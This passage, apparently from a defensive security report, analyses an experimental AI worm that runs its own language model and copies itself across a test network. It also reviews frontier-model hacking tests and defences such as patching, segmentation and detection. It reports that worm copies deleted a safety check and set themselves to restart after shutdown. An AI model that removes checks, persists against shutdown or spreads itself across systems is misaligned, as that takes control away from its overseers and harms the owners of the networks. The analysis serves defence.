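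In the tests behind the 81% figure, Anthropic's models must have been installing copies of some other model, because Palisade had no access to their parameters, which stay on the company's servers. An attacker who used one of Anthropic's models to do the hacking would depend on Anthropic not noticing. The 33% for Qwen is lower but more relevant to an attacker who wants to avoid vendors' controls.

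Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that Palisade had shown an AI agent carrying out "fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks". Watkins thought criminals using AI to speed up familiar attacks were a more realistic concern than a frontier model roaming the internet. He also thought a model as large as Mythos could not feasibly copy itself because of the computing power it needs. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, called the result "more a worm with a planner attached, not consciousness scaling", and thought the new part was the rate of improvement.

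A worm with a planner attached would be enough for a criminal. The objection about size is stronger. Casanova-Mazet put the file that the agent copied at about 119 gigabytes. That is too big for the single 80-gigabyte GPU that the Toronto model needed, and moving it could attract attention. The Toronto worm reduced this problem by using a smaller model and installing it only on machines with GPUs.

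### Which attackers could build one

The Toronto experiment puts an AI worm within reach of a small team with real expertise in AI and security, but little money and no frontier model. Some criminal groups and many governments could assemble such a team. According to the university, Papernot said it is "well understood" that others are working on such worms behind closed doors, though he gave no examples. Governments with large hacking operations gain less, because they can already pay experts to tailor their attacks. Guan and colleagues suggest that these governments might instead combine the technique with careful targeting to keep access to many systems at once.

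Palisade's results suggest that attackers with less expertise in building harnesses could build a worm, but for now the best results require a model that its vendor can cut off. That obstacle will disappear once an open-weight model does as well as Anthropic's did in May. Anthropic's October experiments don't yet enable a new group of attackers. Even if the forecast comes true, cheap devices would do more to keep a worm running than to help somebody build one, because nearly everyone who could build a worm can already afford a $336 GPU.

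None of these experiments tested whether a novice could build a worm. A novice would need a harness from someone else, or a model that could write one and wouldn't refuse. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, surveyed experts for its *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*. When the experts assumed that the ability to build worms had become widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small and the estimates were very uncertain, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would reduce the risk most.

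## Whether it would spread through a defended network

A working AI worm still has to get through networks whose owners are trying to keep it out. Most critics of the experiment began by pointing out that nobody was defending the network in Toronto.

### What the test network lacked

The researchers planted a weakness on every host and let every host reach every other, so a copy of the worm on one machine could attack any of the rest. The network had no active firewall, and no host ran antivirus or endpoint detection (software that watches a machine for suspicious behaviour and blocks it). On three hosts, the worm started with a valid login and only had to gain full control.

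Guan and colleagues acknowledge these limits, calling the density of weak hosts "artificial" and the open layout a "worst-case scenario". They also write that the experiment did not test whether the worm could find a few weak machines among many secure ones or avoid active monitoring.

Michael Agee, who spoke of a "target-rich test environment", told Live Science that the approach was possible but might not work reliably in a "normally, or even minimally, defended enterprise network". Jamieson O'Reilly told Goldman that real companies also have "operational friction", the everyday complications of a working network. Trevor Horwitz used the same phrase and told TechTarget that real networks are a mess of old systems, inconsistent settings and security tools, which he expected to be harder for a worm than "a lab demo".

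Some of that mess would help the worm, though, because it exploits old systems and inconsistent settings. The researchers took eleven of the planted flaws from a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used, so the individual weaknesses were realistic, but it was unrealistic for every machine to have one.

Suppose instead that one host in ten has a weakness. A network with 33 weak hosts would then have 330 machines, and the worm would have to examine the 297 secure ones without knowing which they were. When the Toronto model misidentified a weakness, it had usually either reported one that didn't exist or targeted an ordinary service that was working properly. On a secure machine, any such mistake leads to an attack that can't succeed, wastes time and may set off an alarm. The experiment provides little evidence of how often this would happen. A setup mistake left one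 host secure in 10 of the 15 runs, but the researchers excluded those runs from their results for that host.

A real network might also be easier for a worm to spread through if it keeps the passwords for many machines in one place and the worm reaches them. In one run, which the researchers excluded from their main results, they had accidentally packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread rapidly. The researchers tried to stop every copy after 80 hours but missed one, and that copy spread through the network again.

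### The researchers' reply

Guan and colleagues answer the objection in the preprint, writing that the limits "bound the operational maturity" of their prototype but "do not constrain the threat class". Their core finding is that an AI model's improvised attacks, self-copying and stolen computing power combine into a self-sustaining process. They argue that this holds however capable the present model is, and even though they left out features that would help a worm hide.

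The data support the claims that the worm improvised attacks and copied itself. Copies made further copies for about five generations in an average run and seven in the longest.

The evidence that the worm could sustain itself is weaker. In the main runs, each copy passed its queries back through its parent copies to the first machine, which sent them to the laboratory's shared GPUs. A defender who disconnected that first machine would have cut off every copy from the model. Guan and colleagues write that the worm has no single point of failure, because copies can switch between captured GPU machines. They designed the copies to do this but didn't test it in the main runs. The separate GPU test, in which the researchers supplied the passwords, covered only one step of the process.

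The finding also can't literally hold at any level of ability, since a model that never broke in couldn't sustain a worm. The claim makes more sense as a prediction that better models and better hiding will overcome the defences missing from the test. Results published since June for other models support the prediction about ability. The experiment provides no direct evidence about hiding.

The closest thing to such evidence is behaviour that nobody had asked for. In early experiments, a faulty safety check stopped new copies from starting on certain systems, and several times the parent copy found and deleted it. In two runs, a copy set itself to restart automatically if shut down. The model could therefore get past some unexpected obstacles, but a security team, unlike a faulty check, can respond to what the worm does.

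### Three success rates and a fourth

Most reports that gave a success rate for individual attacks used 44%. Forrester instead quoted 52% for publicly catalogued software flaws and 55% for general types of weakness, such as misconfigurations. All three figures come from the preprint but measure different things.

The 52% and 55% cover only cases where the model had already identified the right weakness. It did that 80.3% of the time for catalogued flaws and 82.6% of the time for general weaknesses. Multiplying the rates for the two stages gives an overall success rate of about 42% for catalogued flaws and 45% for general weaknesses, and the 44% lies between them.

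The 52% and 55% also give every host equal weight, so a host that was compromised on every attempt counts as much as one that resisted 53 attempts out of 54. Guan and colleagues chose this method because hard hosts received many more attempts and would otherwise have dominated the result. They describe the 44% as the rate over all attempts, but it looks like an average over hosts too. Their per-host table adds up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%, while the average of the 33 hosts' rates is about 45%.

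The 34% figure is more useful to a defender, because every attempt is a chance to notice the worm. The same table, totaled by machine type, also shows a limit that the quoted critics did not mention.

| Type of host | Hosts | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected devices | 4 | 91 | 50 | 55% |
| Linux | 25 | 765 | 256 | 33% |
| Windows | 4 | 140 | 31 | 22% |
| All | 33 | 996 | 337 | 34% |

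The worm did worst on Windows, which most office computers run. Guan and colleagues suggest that language models are worse at using Windows text commands because their training text mostly describes managing Windows through its graphical interface. Four Windows hosts are too few for a firm conclusion, since each had its own weakness and some weaknesses are harder to exploit than others. Still, a network of mostly Windows machines might have slowed this worm considerably, even without active defences.

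### What repeated attempts can achieve

The worm's persistence made up for its low success rate. Suppose that each attempt has a 44% chance of success and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − 0.44)³ = 1 − 0.56³ ≈ 0.82, or 82%.

The attempts in Toronto were probably far from independent, mainly because some hosts were much harder to compromise than others. In an extreme case, 88% of attempts might succeed on half the hosts and none on the other half. The average success rate would still be 44%, but three attempts per host would compromise only half the network, and further attempts would add almost nothing.

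The real results lie between these two cases. The hardest host faced 54 attempts over 15 runs, or between three and four per run. If each attempt had a 44% chance of success, the worm would have compromised the host in about 13 runs, but it did so in only one. The host's weakness was the flaw behind the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, so even a famous flaw can be too difficult for a small model to exploit reliably.

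The copies also all used the same model, so a mistake made by one was likely to recur. Some failed attacks seem to have damaged the service they targeted, leaving later copies with nothing to exploit. But several hosts could be entered only with a password stored elsewhere on the network, so once one copy had found the password, another might succeed where earlier copies had failed.

These differences between hosts support Bob Hutchins's complaint that talk of "almost any device" was "emotionally misleading". The worm attacked all 33 hosts, but it compromised two of them in only one run each.

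Repeated attempts help defenders as well. The 659 failures in the table average about six a day in each run. If each failure had a one-in-ten chance of alerting somebody, and these chances were independent, 30 failures would raise at least one alarm 96% of the time. The worm would reach 30 failures in five days, about as long as it needed to reach half the network. Here too, the chances may not be independent, because a monitoring tool that can't recognise a certain kind of attack will miss it every time, and an alarm only helps if somebody acts on it.

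### Whether the result was a surprise

Some practitioners thought the experiment confirmed what they already expected. Cheek wrote that the capability had long been "visible on the horizon for anyone watching the criminal underground", and that the preprint showed only that somebody could build such a worm. If so, the lack of defences matters less, because the researchers only needed to show that the idea works. Martin Reynolds of Harness told TechTarget that the worm mattered less than the broader emergence of autonomous attacks, which often exploit familiar weaknesses.

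Cheek accepted that the worm was slow and often failed, but called the 44% "a baseline" that would rise as open-weight models improve. He added that some researchers and practitioners expected autonomous attacks to become a practical threat within about 12 to 18 months (mid-2027 to early 2028, counting from July 2026). He didn't name them or explain how they reached that estimate.

A reader commenting on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security (2026), shared Hutchins's view that the danger is old, and answered the Toronto team's warning about every connected machine with "But this has always been so." That is true of attacks in general, but the team argues on economic grounds that many more machines could now face an attack tailored to them, and the long history of ordinary malware doesn't refute that.

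Several of these commentators have a commercial interest in the subject. Cheek and O'Reilly work for security companies, Harness sells tools for building security into software development, and Forrester ended its article by inviting clients to book a session on the topic. Forrester nevertheless wrote that this version of the worm would probably have been easy to detect on a working network, because it moved slowly and lacked mature ways of hiding. That judgement is somewhat more credible because a firm that sells security advice gains little by playing down a threat.

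### A harder network and stronger models

In December, a UK government test provided much better evidence about secured networks. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network with "no intentionally planted route to compromise". *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

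| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two successful models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built or repaired their own tools when existing ones didn't work. The institute had not seen this behavior in its earlier simulated networks. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

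After this result, critics can no longer assume that AI attackers in general need a network full of planted weaknesses, though they can still argue that the Toronto worm does. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and a 2025 model small enough for a single GPU would almost certainly have failed too. A worm also couldn't carry GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI hasn't released the model's parameters. The institute tested Astra with its safeguards against hacking switched off, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results.

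The test examined whether a model could find and exploit a route through the network, which is a different task from spreading copies of itself. A setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Like the Toronto experiment, the test therefore does not show what would happen if defenders tried to stop the attack.

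It does suggest that they might have much less time to do so. The Toronto worm took days to spread, but GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. At that speed, an attack could start after the staff went home and finish before they returned.

Guan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which an AI system called ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten professional penetration testers, who are hired to break into systems and report weaknesses, on a real organisation's network. ARTEMIS relied on large closed models and did not copy itself, so the study is evidence about breaking into real networks rather than about worms.

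### Attacks outside the laboratory

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. These methods were similar to the Toronto worm's, and no researcher had weakened the real systems to suit an experiment.

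Criminals and state-backed groups have been using AI systems deliberately. Martin (2026) wrote on 24 November, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, that the NCSC had reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combine security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

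The NCSC's findings partly support both sides of the dispute. The agency found that open models are now helping attackers break into real organisations, without exploiting any new kind of weakness. But it also said that the tools are noisy and easy to detect, and that standard security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. It warned that future tools might be stealthier.

According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), officials had said earlier in November that experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The two statements are compatible because attackers can switch to AI tools without the total number of attacks growing as fast as the number of known flaws.

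These reports document attackers using open models, which is only part of what the Toronto team demonstrated. None describes a worm in the wild that carries its own model, or any other software that spreads by itself. The reports can't rule out such a worm, because a victim may notice failed logins or missing data without learning where the attacker's model was running. Investigators could therefore mistake an early AI worm for an ordinary break-in.

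## How far patching helps

Tom Vazdar told Live Science that "you can't patch your way out of it", because an AI worm doesn't depend on one kind of flaw and "finds another" hole when one is patched. In the same article, Bob Hutchins said that organisations could still protect themselves by patching promptly and using strong passwords and multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity on top of the password. Both can be right, because Vazdar was talking about stopping an outbreak and Hutchins about protecting an organisation's own machines.

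### What one patch achieves

A single patch, installed everywhere, would have stopped WannaCry, but the Toronto worm's targets had different weaknesses, so no single patch would have stopped it. Guan and colleagues write that fixing one weakness "may close an individual attack path" but leaves the others open.

The prototype couldn't discover zero-days, so a host with every known flaw fixed and no setup mistakes should have been safe from it. The researchers didn't compare patched and unpatched networks, so they couldn't measure how much patching slows the worm.

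Suppose a server has three unrelated weaknesses, each of which gives the worm a 44% chance of getting in. The chance that at least one of them works is 1 − 0.56³, or 82%. Fixing one weakness lowers it to 69%, fixing a second lowers it to 44%, and fixing the last lowers it to zero. The last fix therefore reduces the risk more than three times as much as the first. A company with three such servers and time for only three fixes would prevent about twice as many break-ins by fixing every weakness on one server as by fixing one weakness on each.

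Some attacks need two weaknesses in a row, so fixing one can be enough to stop them. The Hacker News mentions a host that the worm entered through a flaw in file-sharing software before using a setup mistake to gain full control. Fixing the first flaw would have kept the worm out. Patching one machine can also protect others, because the worm could enter some hosts only with a password it had found elsewhere.

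### Weaknesses that no update removes

A company that installed every available update and changed nothing else would still have many weaknesses that the Toronto worm could attack. Patches can't fix reused passwords, unchanged factory passwords or databases that anyone on the network can read, and no outside vendor will issue patches for the web applications that many companies write themselves. Once the worm had identified a weakness, it succeeded 55% of the time against general ones like these and 52% of the time against catalogued software flaws.

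Patching has the same limit against ordinary break-ins. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of the breaches in the company's yearly study began with a software flaw. Flaws were the most common way in for the first time in 19 years, ahead of stolen passwords, but more than two-thirds of breaches began some other way.

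Hutchins's other two measures deal with passwords. Against this worm, a unique password matters more than a strong one, because the worm's copies shared every password they found and a strong password used on two machines opens both. Multifactor authentication would make a stolen password useless by itself at any login that requires a second proof of identity. Printers, cameras and automated accounts often don't require one, and the Toronto team didn't test multifactor authentication. In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated, Kutscher (2026) warned that attackers often get past it by deceiving people over the phone.

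Old machines are a separate problem because manufacturers eventually stop issuing updates for them. The Toronto network included Windows Server 2008 R2, for which Microsoft ended regular support in 2020. Mike Wilkes, head of security at Aikido Security, told TechTarget that large companies tend to have many legacy systems and devices that nobody manages. He still agreed with Hutchins that "all the boring controls remain the path to mitigation", and told companies not to waste money on products advertised as protection against AI malware. His advice is more credible because his employer sells security products.

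### Flaws newer than the model

Three of the test flaws became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training. The worm relied on published information in its local library to attack them.

| Flaw | What it allows | Successful attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marimo (programming software) | Break in over the network | 13 of 27 | 48% |
| Copy Fail (Linux) | Gain full control once inside | 13 of 23 | 57% |
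| Dirty Frag (Linux) | Gain full control once inside | 15 of 17 | 88% |
| All | – | 41 of 67 | 61% |

The worm did better on these three flaws than on the 33 main hosts, where its success rate was 44%. This is partly because two of the three were of the type it handled best. Its combined rate on the two Linux flaws was 70%, close to the 72% that Guan and colleagues report for older weaknesses of the same type, so the gap in the model's training seems to have made little difference.

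But the library entries contained more than warnings. For the Linux flaws, Guan and colleagues write that one document with "publicly available exploit instructions" was enough. Many advisories describe a flaw without explaining how to attack it, and the experiment doesn't show how well the worm would do with only those advisories.

Guan and colleagues say on their project website that the prototype can exploit new vulnerabilities "within hours of disclosure". They didn't time this in the experiment, but human attackers already work that fast. The Hacker News reports that the Marimo flaw became public on 8 April and that the security firm Sysdig saw attacks on its decoy machines less than ten hours later.

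### The race between disclosure and repair

A software maker usually announces a flaw and releases the patch at the same time. Attackers also learn about it from the announcement, so owners have to install the patch before attackers work out how to use the flaw.

*Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, attackers exploited 91% of vulnerabilities with public sample attack code within 48 hours, and the fastest took 35 minutes. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Google's measure of the average time from a patch's release to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025. The average is negative because it includes zero-days, which are attacked before a patch exists. Fast patching can't prevent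 those attacks.

*The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) seems to contradict these figures. Heaton, of the British consultancy Steelwise, analysed 1,656 flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains. The median gap between a flaw's publication and confirmation that attackers had used it was 272 days, and for 47% of the flaws the gap was more than a year.

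The two sets of figures cover different flaws. CrowdStrike counted those with public attack code, which are the easiest to exploit quickly. Heaton's gap is probably too long, because the catalogue only began in 2021 and lists many older flaws years after attackers first used them. It is still useful evidence that older flaws matter too. By Heaton's count, about 30% of the flaws entered the catalogue within 30 days of publication. A company that patched everything within 30 days would have fixed the other 70% before attacks on them were officially confirmed, though not always before the first attack.

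Few companies are that fast. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* gives Verizon's figures for more than 13,000 organisations. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in the latest study, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the financial research company Moody's found a longer median, 87 days, for flaws that attackers were known to use.

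*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports data that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case. By that measure, 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the median time from detecting a case to closing it was only nine days. Organisations evidently fix many machines quickly and then take months over the rest. This pattern is poor protection against a worm, which can use the machines that are patched last. Qualys estimated that about 47 million cases had no repair in prospect.

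### A 30-day cycle against a five-day worm

In a hypothetical case, a company installs updates every 30 days, and a flaw becomes public just after the latest round. The worm enters a day later and spreads as fast as it did in Toronto.

| Day | Company | Worm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Vendor publishes the flaw and a patch | – |
| 1 | Waits for the next round of updates | Enters through one host |
| 6 | Still waiting | Has reached half the network |
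| 8 | Still waiting | Has copies on 62% of hosts |
| 30 | Installs the patch | – |

The patch arrives 24 days after the worm has reached half the network, but this comparison understates how much regular patching helps. The worm took five days to spread through many weaknesses, most of them years old, and the new patch would protect only the hosts with the new flaw. A company that actually updated every 30 days would have fixed the old software flaws long before day 0, so the worm would have had far fewer hosts to attack.

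The table also assumes that the worm is already inside and that nobody responds for a month. Companies can install an urgent patch outside the normal schedule, and The Hacker News advised them to start with machines that face the internet. Rushing every patch is risky, because a faulty one can break the systems it is supposed to protect. Guan and colleagues therefore want tools that test patches automatically, as well as forecasts of how long a patch will take to arrive.

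In other respects, the table overstates how much patching helps. A patch closes the way in but doesn't remove a running copy of the worm or change the passwords the worm has stolen. Restarting a machine would probably have stopped most copies of the prototype, which had no built-in way to survive a restart. But Guan and colleagues warn that surviving copies elsewhere could attack a repaired host again. They also expect the five days to shrink as models and hardware get faster.

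### Spending more or choosing better

Gary McGraw told Goldman that defenders already know what to do but are chronically short of money. He praised the companies in Project Glasswing for spending "literally millions of dollars finding and fixing bugs" and told everyone else to "fix your damn software."

Ari Herbert-Voss, who was OpenAI's first security hire and now runs the AI security startup RunSybil, disagreed that spending was the main problem. He told Goldman that most organisations have more flaws than they can realistically fix, so they need to know "what actually matters for an attacker to gain control". He also said organisations will fall behind if they keep patching "on human timelines".

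Heaton's data support Herbert-Voss. The 1,656 flaws with confirmed attacks are less than 1% of the roughly 248,000 public records that Steelwise examined, so a company that treats all flaws alike will spend most of its effort on ones that attackers may never use. But an AI worm would make past attacks a less reliable guide, because it can write attacks for flaws that criminals ignored. Herbert-Voss's test would remain more reliable, since it is based on what an attacker can reach through a flaw. A minor flaw on a machine that stores administrator passwords could matter more than a famous one on an isolated printer.

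But the Verizon study suggests that choosing the right flaws to fix first isn't enough. CISA publishes a free, official catalogue of those flaws. The median organisation had only 16 of them to deal with in 2025, yet organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws in the catalogue. One flaw can affect thousands of machines, and repairing them all takes staff and money, as McGraw argued.

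Abbasi thinks that no amount of extra staff or tools can close the gap. Cases involving catalogued flaws rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, while the speed of repair hardly changed. Qualys sells the automated repair that Abbasi recommends instead. Its data show that organisations fixed more cases in 2025 than in any earlier year, which suggests that extra effort gets more machines repaired, though not enough to keep up.

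McGraw's remedy could add to the backlog, because every flaw a software maker fixes means another patch for its customers to install. Verizon told companies to prepare for an influx of patches as AI finds flaws faster. The money therefore has to reach the customers' IT departments as well as the software makers.

David Lie, who expected AI to help with the repairs, told Scientific American that finding weaknesses and fixing them are "mirrors of each other". The Toronto results support his view on finding weaknesses. The model identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts, and although it took over the host in only 44%, a defender needs only the diagnosis. It also reported flaws that didn't exist, which somebody would have to check. Repairing is less like attacking, because a failed attack does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad repair can shut down a working system. Guan and colleagues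 propose adapting their worm to find and patch weaknesses, but they haven't reported any tests of this.

For old systems that can't be patched, Forrester recommended interim protections such as virtual patching. This usually means putting a filter in front of the machine to block traffic that would exploit a known flaw, without changing the software itself. But a filter that recognises one published attack may miss a new version written by an AI model. A network filter also wouldn't detect an attack that takes place entirely inside the machine, as with Copy Fail and Dirty Frag.

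### Advice to ordinary users

Papernot gave the public much the same advice that Hutchins gave organisations. He told U of T Engineering that people should keep their devices up to date, use strong passwords and turn on multifactor authentication. "Every door you close is one less way in," he said, and added that an update was worth a few minutes of rebooting.

In the interview eNCA carried, he said the likely new targets included a corner coffee shop and a rarely used laptop in a basement, and admitted that many people don't install the fixes already available to them. Automatic updates would probably help more than another appeal to install fixes. For a camera or TV box that no longer gets updates, the safest choice is to disconnect or replace it.

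## Detecting the worm and limiting its spread

A company that can't fix every weakness can still try to detect the worm early and limit how many machines it can reach. Guan and colleagues recommend both, and write on their project website that there is "no single defence" against the threat.

### What defenders could see

The prototype left traces at almost every step. Michael Agee listed several for Live Science, Jamieson O'Reilly described another to Goldman, and Guan and colleagues named three that appeared consistently in their experiments.

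| Signal | Who pointed it out | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| One machine contacts many others in turn (network scanning) | Agee | IT staff listing the machines on the network |
| Repeated failed attacks, or attempts to gain administrator rights | Agee, Forrester | A security test |
| The same login used on many hosts | Guan and colleagues | An administrator's maintenance program |
| New keys for remote login appear on hosts | Guan and colleagues | Staff setting up servers |
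| Regular messages over unusual network ports | Guan and colleagues | Software written in-house |
| Heavy use of GPUs | Guan and colleagues, Forrester | Video editing or AI work |
| Transfers of very large files | O'Reilly | Backups |

The worm's repeated logins are probably the easiest behaviour to distinguish from normal work. Most employees log in to only a few machines, and administrators' programs usually run from known machines at known times. The worm also needed the repeated logins to enter some hosts.

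Guan and colleagues write that the prototype didn't conceal its use of its victims' computing power, and Forrester warned about "AI PCs" without proper monitoring. A workstation whose GPU runs at full load all night would look odd in most offices, though not in a company that trains AI models. In the main Toronto runs, the load fell on the laboratory's shared GPUs, so nobody has seen how that load would look on a real victim's machine.

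The worm could modify its own code once it controlled a host, so the researchers didn't rely on its logs alone and checked each host directly. Similarly, a company can't rely only on logs from a machine that an attacker fully controls. It also needs monitoring that runs elsewhere, such as on the network equipment.

### How far the signals can be trusted

The researchers deliberately left out anything that would help the prototype hide. They call the three signals they identified "artefacts" of that choice and warn that a criminal's worm might not produce them. The test network also had no active monitoring, so the experiment shows which traces this prototype left, but not how often a security team would catch it or a stealthier worm.

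Some signals are more likely than others to work against later worms. A worm's author can choose almost any network port, but every worm has to contact machines that its current host had no reason to contact before. *AI-Powered Computer Worm Reveals New Cybersecurity Threat*, an article in Security Boulevard, makes the same point as Dan Lahav, that an AI system's errors could set off existing defences. Failed attacks create detectable activity even when the author is careful, but this signal will weaken as models make fewer mistakes.

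A worm that runs its own AI model also can't easily avoid the large file transfers that O'Reilly described. Experts had made a similar argument to Live Science in May about Palisade's self-replication study, pointing to hundreds of gigabytes crossing a monitored company network.

The Toronto model is smaller than that, since it fits on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Copying 80 gigabytes over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second takes about 11 minutes. The worm would also make few such transfers, because only the five GPU machines among the 33 hosts would need the model, so a company that watched only for model files could miss most of the infections. The main runs involved no model transfers, because the laboratory's GPUs already had the model.

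As O'Reilly expected, this signal will weaken as models shrink. A model with 9 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up 4.5 gigabytes, no more than many software updates, and would cross the same connection in 36 seconds.

If one model is split across several cheap devices, as in Anthropic's TV-box experiment, each device receives only a small file, but the devices must exchange data constantly while the model runs. *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Arntz, 2026) mentions both this sustained communication and large transfers as possible signs of such a worm, but in most homes nobody monitors the network.

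### Dividing the network

In a flat network, every host can connect to every other, so n hosts form n × (n − 1) pairs, counting A to B and B to A separately. The Toronto network had 33 hosts and therefore 33 × 32 = 1,056 pairs.

Segmentation divides the network into groups and blocks traffic between them, usually with a firewall. If the same 33 hosts form three closed groups of 11, each host can reach only 10 others, and 33 × 10 = 330 pairs remain. Microsegmentation uses much smaller groups, sometimes a single machine or program.

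| Design | Hosts that each machine can reach | Ordered pairs | Most hosts a worm could infect, including the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flat network | 32 | 1,056 | 33 |
| Three groups of 11 | 10 | 330 | 11 |
| Eleven groups of three | 2 | 66 | 3 |

In an average Toronto run, the worm copied itself to 62% of the hosts. At that rate it would have infected about seven machines in a closed group of 11, compared with 20 in the flat network. The number might be lower, because some of the passwords it needed would be on machines in other groups. Guan and colleagues write that "even basic segmentation would substantially limit the worm's reach". They didn't test this, but for closed groups it follows from the arithmetic. *Micro-Segmentation Anomaly Detection in Zero-Trust Software-Defined Network Fabrics* (2026) cites an earlier comparison by Basta and colleagues, who found microsegmented networks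 much less vulnerable to attack than flat ones.

Smaller groups can also make an outbreak die out. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes how Kephart and White modelled computer viruses as epidemics and found that an infection persists only above a threshold set by how often machines infect one another and how quickly somebody cleans them. Suppose a copy has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of infecting each machine it can reach before IT staff remove it. In the flat network, a copy infects 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 others on average, so the outbreak grows. In a group of 11, it infects 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so each generation is about half the size of the last.

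Segmentation also helps with detection. If a copy of the worm scans the other two groups, the firewall will refuse its connections and keep a record of each one that somebody can check.

### When a password or an administrator crosses the groups

The worm can't use a stolen password on a machine it can't connect to. But few companies can completely isolate groups of machines from each other, because departments share files and IT staff need access to all the machines to maintain them.

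If the firewall lets one web server in the first group connect to one database in the second, that adds one pair, for a total of 331. But if the two machines share a password, a worm on the web server can log in to the database and attack the rest of the second group from there, which raises the number of machines at risk from 11 to 22.

An administrator's account is more dangerous. If the administrator's laptop may connect to all 22 machines outside its own group, the number of open connections rises only from 330 to 352, but a worm that captures the laptop and the account can reach all 33 hosts. The number of open connections is a poor measure of safety, and a company should first check which accounts and machines can connect across groups. It can reduce the danger by giving administrators a separate account for each group.

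Crossings can also restart an outbreak that was dying out. If a shared account lets every copy reach a second group of 11, each copy can reach 21 machines, and the average number it infects in the invented example rises from 0.5 to 1.05. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) works through a similar case for harmful instructions that spread between AI agents. Neither of two classes of agent could sustain the spread alone, but when they infected each other the growth factor was 1.092. Isolating the agents and preventing the instructions from persisting reduced it to 0.381. Matsuoka chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so the figures aren't measurements of any worm.

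### Checking every request

Segmentation does not stop traffic that the firewall permits. A zero-trust network checks every request for access, even those from inside the network. Guan and colleagues recommend this design because a worm depends on moving from machine to machine after it gets in.

Suppose the worm has taken over a receptionist's laptop and found the password for the payroll database.

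1. In a flat network, the laptop connects to the database and the worm logs in.
2. In a segmented network, the firewall blocks the connection because reception and payroll are in different groups. If the worm is on a payroll clerk's computer instead, the firewall lets it through.
3. In a zero-trust network, the request first goes to a checkpoint, which considers the user, the device and what they want to open. The password is correct, but the receptionist's laptop has no business with payroll, so the checkpoint refuses.
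4. If the request comes from the clerk's own computer, the checkpoint may allow it. The worm can then do what the clerk can do in the payroll program, but it can't use that permission to take over other machines.

*Breaking Ambient Trust* (2026) reports a test of the difference between the second and third steps. On a network of three machines, the firewall let a user called Alice reach a server. All seven attacks used that permission to reach the server, and one of them exploited a zero-day. The researchers then added their own system, NetZone, which attaches each user's permissions to the traffic. It blocked all seven attacks, while legitimate traffic kept 99.9% of its speed. Because NetZone limits where traffic can go, it didn't need to recognise the flaw. However, the test was tiny, and none of the attackers was an AI worm that could look for another way in.

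Zero trust also gives little protection when the captured account can do almost everything, as many administrators' accounts can. It is harder to apply to old or simple devices. *Micro-Segmentation Anomaly Detection in Zero-Trust Software-Defined Network Fabrics* notes that early systems that ran on each machine isolated it well but used a lot of its resources. Printers and cameras can rarely run such software, so the network equipment has to restrict their connections.

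### Decoys

Forrester called microsegmentation essential and suggested adding decoys, which are fake machines or services. Employees have no reason to use them, so contact with one rarely has an innocent cause.

Suppose a company adds three decoys to a network of 33 hosts, and a worm that can't recognise them picks its targets at random. The chance that its first ten targets include no decoy is

(26 × 25 × 24) / (36 × 35 × 34) ≈ 0.36,

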